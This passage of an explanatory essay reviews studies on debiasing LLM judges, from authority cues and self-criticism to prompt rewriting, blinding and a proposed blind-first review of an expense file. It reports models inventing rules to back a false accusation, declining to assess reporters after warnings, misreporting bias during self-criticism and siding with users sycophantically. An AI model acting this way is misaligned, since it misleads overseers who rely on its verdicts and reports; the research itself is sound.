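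|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Authority | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Complexity | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Anchoring | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the misleading prompts must have steered the models towards particular wrong answers on image questions, rather than just confusing them.

Dietrich and colleagues then tried two remedies. In a bias audit, they told the model to identify and disregard potentially misleading cues before it answered. In the other, they showed the model one example of a biased prompt that had led to a wrong answer and asked it to avoid the same error. The audit raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions, and the example raised it by 4.0 and 24.9. Neither restored accuracy to its level with the plain prompt. If these gains are averages over the three misleading prompts, accuracy reached about 79% on text questions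 with the audit and 41% on image questions with the example.

The large gain from the example may not reflect better reading of the images. A model that learned only to rule out the suggested answer and guess among the other three would score 33%. The cues were also designed to mislead, so the experiment could not show whether either remedy would make a model reject an expert who was right.

### Judges that criticise their own verdicts

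A judge can also audit itself after giving its verdict. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a warning given beforehand. Three judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, with 500 samples for each of seven biases. The test closest to the expense file concerned authority. The researchers added invented citations and institutional references only to the wrong answers.

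| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning that names the bias | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The warning worked better than self-criticism here for all three judges. Of the 106 cases where Claude Opus 4.6 initially chose the wrong answer, self-criticism corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. The totals imply that the warning spoiled only about three correct choices. Yin and colleagues found that during self-criticism the model often recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still reported no bias because the chosen answer was relevant to the question. The model had to say whether bias had influenced its verdict, and it could answer "no" without checking whether the verdict was right. A judge of the expense file could similarly notice that nobody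 had supported the accusation, yet defend its verdict because the missing receipt is relevant.

Self-criticism was more dependable than the warning across the other biases. It improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, while the warning improved 13 and slightly worsened seven. Describing the verdict under review as another model's rather than the judge's own made almost no difference.

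Both remedies named the bias to look for, which a designer often can't do. When Yin and colleagues instead asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for "any systematic bias", the average gain across the seven biases fell from 3.1 to 1.8 points, and the gain on authority bias fell from 5.6 to 2.0. They call the general version nearly as effective, which is true for some biases but not for authority bias.

The authority test has the same weakness as the radiology study. The citations always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that simply penalised citations would have done very well.

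### Detecting and rewriting the cue

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, turned self-help into a procedure with separate steps, which they call self-adaptive cognitive debiasing:

1. **Detect.** Split the prompt into sentences and decide whether any of them contains a cognitive bias. If none does, answer the prompt.
2. **Analyse.** Identify the kind of bias in the suspect sentences.
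3. **Rewrite.** Reword the prompt to remove the bias, then go back to the first step.

They tested it on questions with two possible answers in finance, medicine and law, after adding cues that favoured the wrong one. One cue stated that most people chose the wrong answer. Another stated that it was the answer to 70% of the questions, and a third threatened severe punishment if the model chose the other answer and was wrong. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the three cues and a version that combined several.

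| Method | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 61.5% | 32.3% | 50.0% |
| Warning | 72.0% | 43.3% | 64.3% |
| Biased and unbiased examples | 24.5% | 13.8% | 51.5% |
| Self-help | 92.5% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| Detect, analyse and rewrite | 95.0% | 89.8% | 94.0% |

Rewriting worked far better than warning the model. When several cues appeared together in the medical questions, GPT-4o got every question wrong both without a remedy and with the warning, but 88% right with the full procedure. The separate steps mattered less for GPT-4o, which did nearly as well with simple self-help, than for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy in finance was 62.0% with self-help and 85.3% with the full procedure. Leaving out the analysis lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 9 to 21 points, depending on the field.

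These cues were unusually easy to remove because each was a stock statement added to an otherwise clean question. The main results also don't include a condition without a cue, so they don't show how close the rewritten prompts came to the original questions.

A more basic problem is that two of the three cues could be legitimate information. A sound judge would use the fact that 70% of the questions had the same answer, if it were true, and would need more certainty before risking a mistake that really carried a severe penalty. A rewriting model that deletes such sentences changes the task. In the expense file, it might delete a rule that false accusations are especially harmful, or treat the client's letter as an attempt to influence the judge. Lyu and colleagues leave LLM judges to future work, so their study doesn't show how often this would happen.

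### When a warning makes the model discard evidence

The most detailed evidence of overcorrection comes from *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's game, a model has to work out which of two urns some coloured chips came from. It sees one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. The reports are true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to estimate the figure. An estimate of 0.5 gives the report no weight, and the researchers count it as declining to assess the reporter. They varied the description of the reporter, for example by race, and kept the evidence the same.

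A mild warning that the reports "are not always accurate" lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's average trust only from 0.83 to 0.77 in the sessions where the model, set to low reasoning effort, did assess the reporter. But the model declined to make an assessment far more often, with the rate rising from 34% to 72% for reporters described as Black and from 13% to 37% for those described as white.

The two changes can be combined into one figure:

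overall trust = share assessed × trust when assessed + share declined × 0.5

When the same trust figures were used for both groups, overall trust fell from about 0.72 to 0.58 for Black-described reporters and from 0.79 to 0.67 for white-described ones. The correct figure was 0.80 throughout. An auditor who looked only at the assessed reporters would see only a small fall, from 0.83 to 0.77, and miss most of the damage.

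A second instruction told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the reporter as it would anyone else. The model then declined to assess 63% to 93% of reporters in each group, including those with no description to ignore. The instruction should only have removed the effect of the description, although an estimate of 0.5 is not absurd for a stranger with no track record.

A record of past accuracy worked better. Over twelve rounds, Arnold and colleagues scored the model's estimates and told it after each round whether the report had been true. Its average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, and the racial gap almost disappeared. Scoring alone did not help this model. When it never learned which reports were true, it declined nearly every reporter in the first round, and its estimates stayed at 0.5 in all twelve. An accounts department that knows how a reviewer's earlier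 flags turned out could show the judge that record.

The instructions tested on LLM judges have had milder side effects. The guard instruction that cut harmful flips from 18% to 5% also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning against prior scores, which left one text's score almost half a point lower whenever the note was present.

### Better judgement or a different threshold

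A warning is also a cue because it suggests which mistake to worry about, so it may shift the judge's threshold without improving its discrimination.

Shahriar and colleagues measured a similar effect in code review. They gave eight models the same functions and asked them either to verify that the code followed security guidelines or to identify possible violations. On average, asking for violations raised the share of flawed functions the models caught by 19.6 percentage points, but it also raised the share of sound functions they wrongly flagged by 18.3 points. Almost all of the apparent improvement came from the models flagging more functions, whether or not they were flawed.

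Compared with a neutral prompt, 14 of the study's 48 combinations of model and cue raised detection more than false alarms. The largest advantage was 3.6 points, and none of the 14 involved a commercial model. The models tested could barely do the task, so a cue might still help a more capable judge look in the right place.

The cues had more effect on flaws that a reviewer can find only by following the program's logic. Information about the code's author shifted detection of these flaws by 17.0 points on average, compared with 8.6 for flaws with a recognisable pattern. For earlier verdicts, the figures were 16.8 and 10.5. This fits a threshold shift, because difficult cases lie closer to the threshold. An accusation, or a warning about one, probably affects the judgement of an ambiguous expense file more than that of a file with an obviously forged bill.

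### Removing the cue

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can ignore something it has read when told to. They used 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario came both with the person's race and gender and in a blind version without them. The table shows how far the models' answers were from their blind answers, measured in log odds of "yes". A distance of 1 means the odds changed by a factor of about 2.7.

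| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Yet the instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, and with the redacted copy no significant difference remained. This is possible because a model can treat all groups alike while approving many more or many fewer people than it would have blind. Someone who checked only for differences between groups would have judged the redacted copy a success. The distances from the blind answers probably overstate the practical effect, since a model already almost certain to say "yes" can move a long way on this scale without changing its answer.

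Redaction failed here because the original text was still in the conversation. A model can avoid this problem by sending the redacted text to a fresh copy of itself, which people can't do. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for this, but the models used it in only 8% to 35% of cases when told to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but 18% to 33% of the calls still contained gendered pronouns. Having a program do the redaction is therefore safer than leaving it to the judge.

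When the researchers gave each model the answer from a properly blinded copy of itself, the models mostly adopted it, and their decisions became fairer and much less sycophantic. In a minority of cases, a model overrode the blind answer in the user's favour.

### Judging blind, then reading the note

Removing the note completely loses information if the reviewer knew something that isn't in the file. Forensic scientists handle this problem with linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners study the evidence before they learn about the suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on this order partly because it had wrongly identified a man from a fingerprint in the Mayfield case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version, which starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For instance,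 a handwriting expert examines the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting.

For the expense file, the procedure could have four steps:

1. The judge reads the file without the reviewer's note and gives a verdict, a probability of fraud and its reasons.
2. A program saves this answer so that the judge can't alter it.
3. The judge reads the note. It may change its verdict only if it names a new fact that justifies the change.
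4. A person checks every changed verdict.

The bare flag would not justify a change, but a reason that the judge could confirm might.

A program can do the third step by applying Bayes' rule to the blind judge's probability, so the judge never has to read the accusation. This works only if the judge's probabilities are reliable, the department knows how accurate the reviewer is, and the reviewer relied on separate evidence.

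When the judge reads the note, its earlier blind verdict offers limited protection. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* describes an experiment in which people determined the manner of death in cases with a single gunshot wound. Participants who judged the autopsy evidence first still changed their conclusions to fit the contextual information they saw later. Some of those changes may have been right, since an autopsy adds relatively little in such cases. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is more concerning, because it adopted a suggested T-shirt price far more often after giving its own price than when it saw the suggestion first. The prompt that made the later suggestion also questioned the model's answer, so the second prompt to a judge should present the note neutrally.

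Requiring a reason doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can invent one. Some of the agentic judges that received a false expert note made up requirements to support it. A person or program has to be able to check the reason against the file.

Christian and Mazor have tested the two most important parts of this procedure, actually removing the cue and showing a model the answer it gave without it. They used two models, and their cues were demographic details and users' opinions, not accusations. The full sequence for LLM judges, with a saved verdict, a later note and a required reason, is still only a proposal, as is the version that uses Bayes' rule. The sequence's most dependable benefit is the saved verdict, because it lets the department see exactly which decisions the note changed and, once it learns the truth about those files, count how many changes were right.
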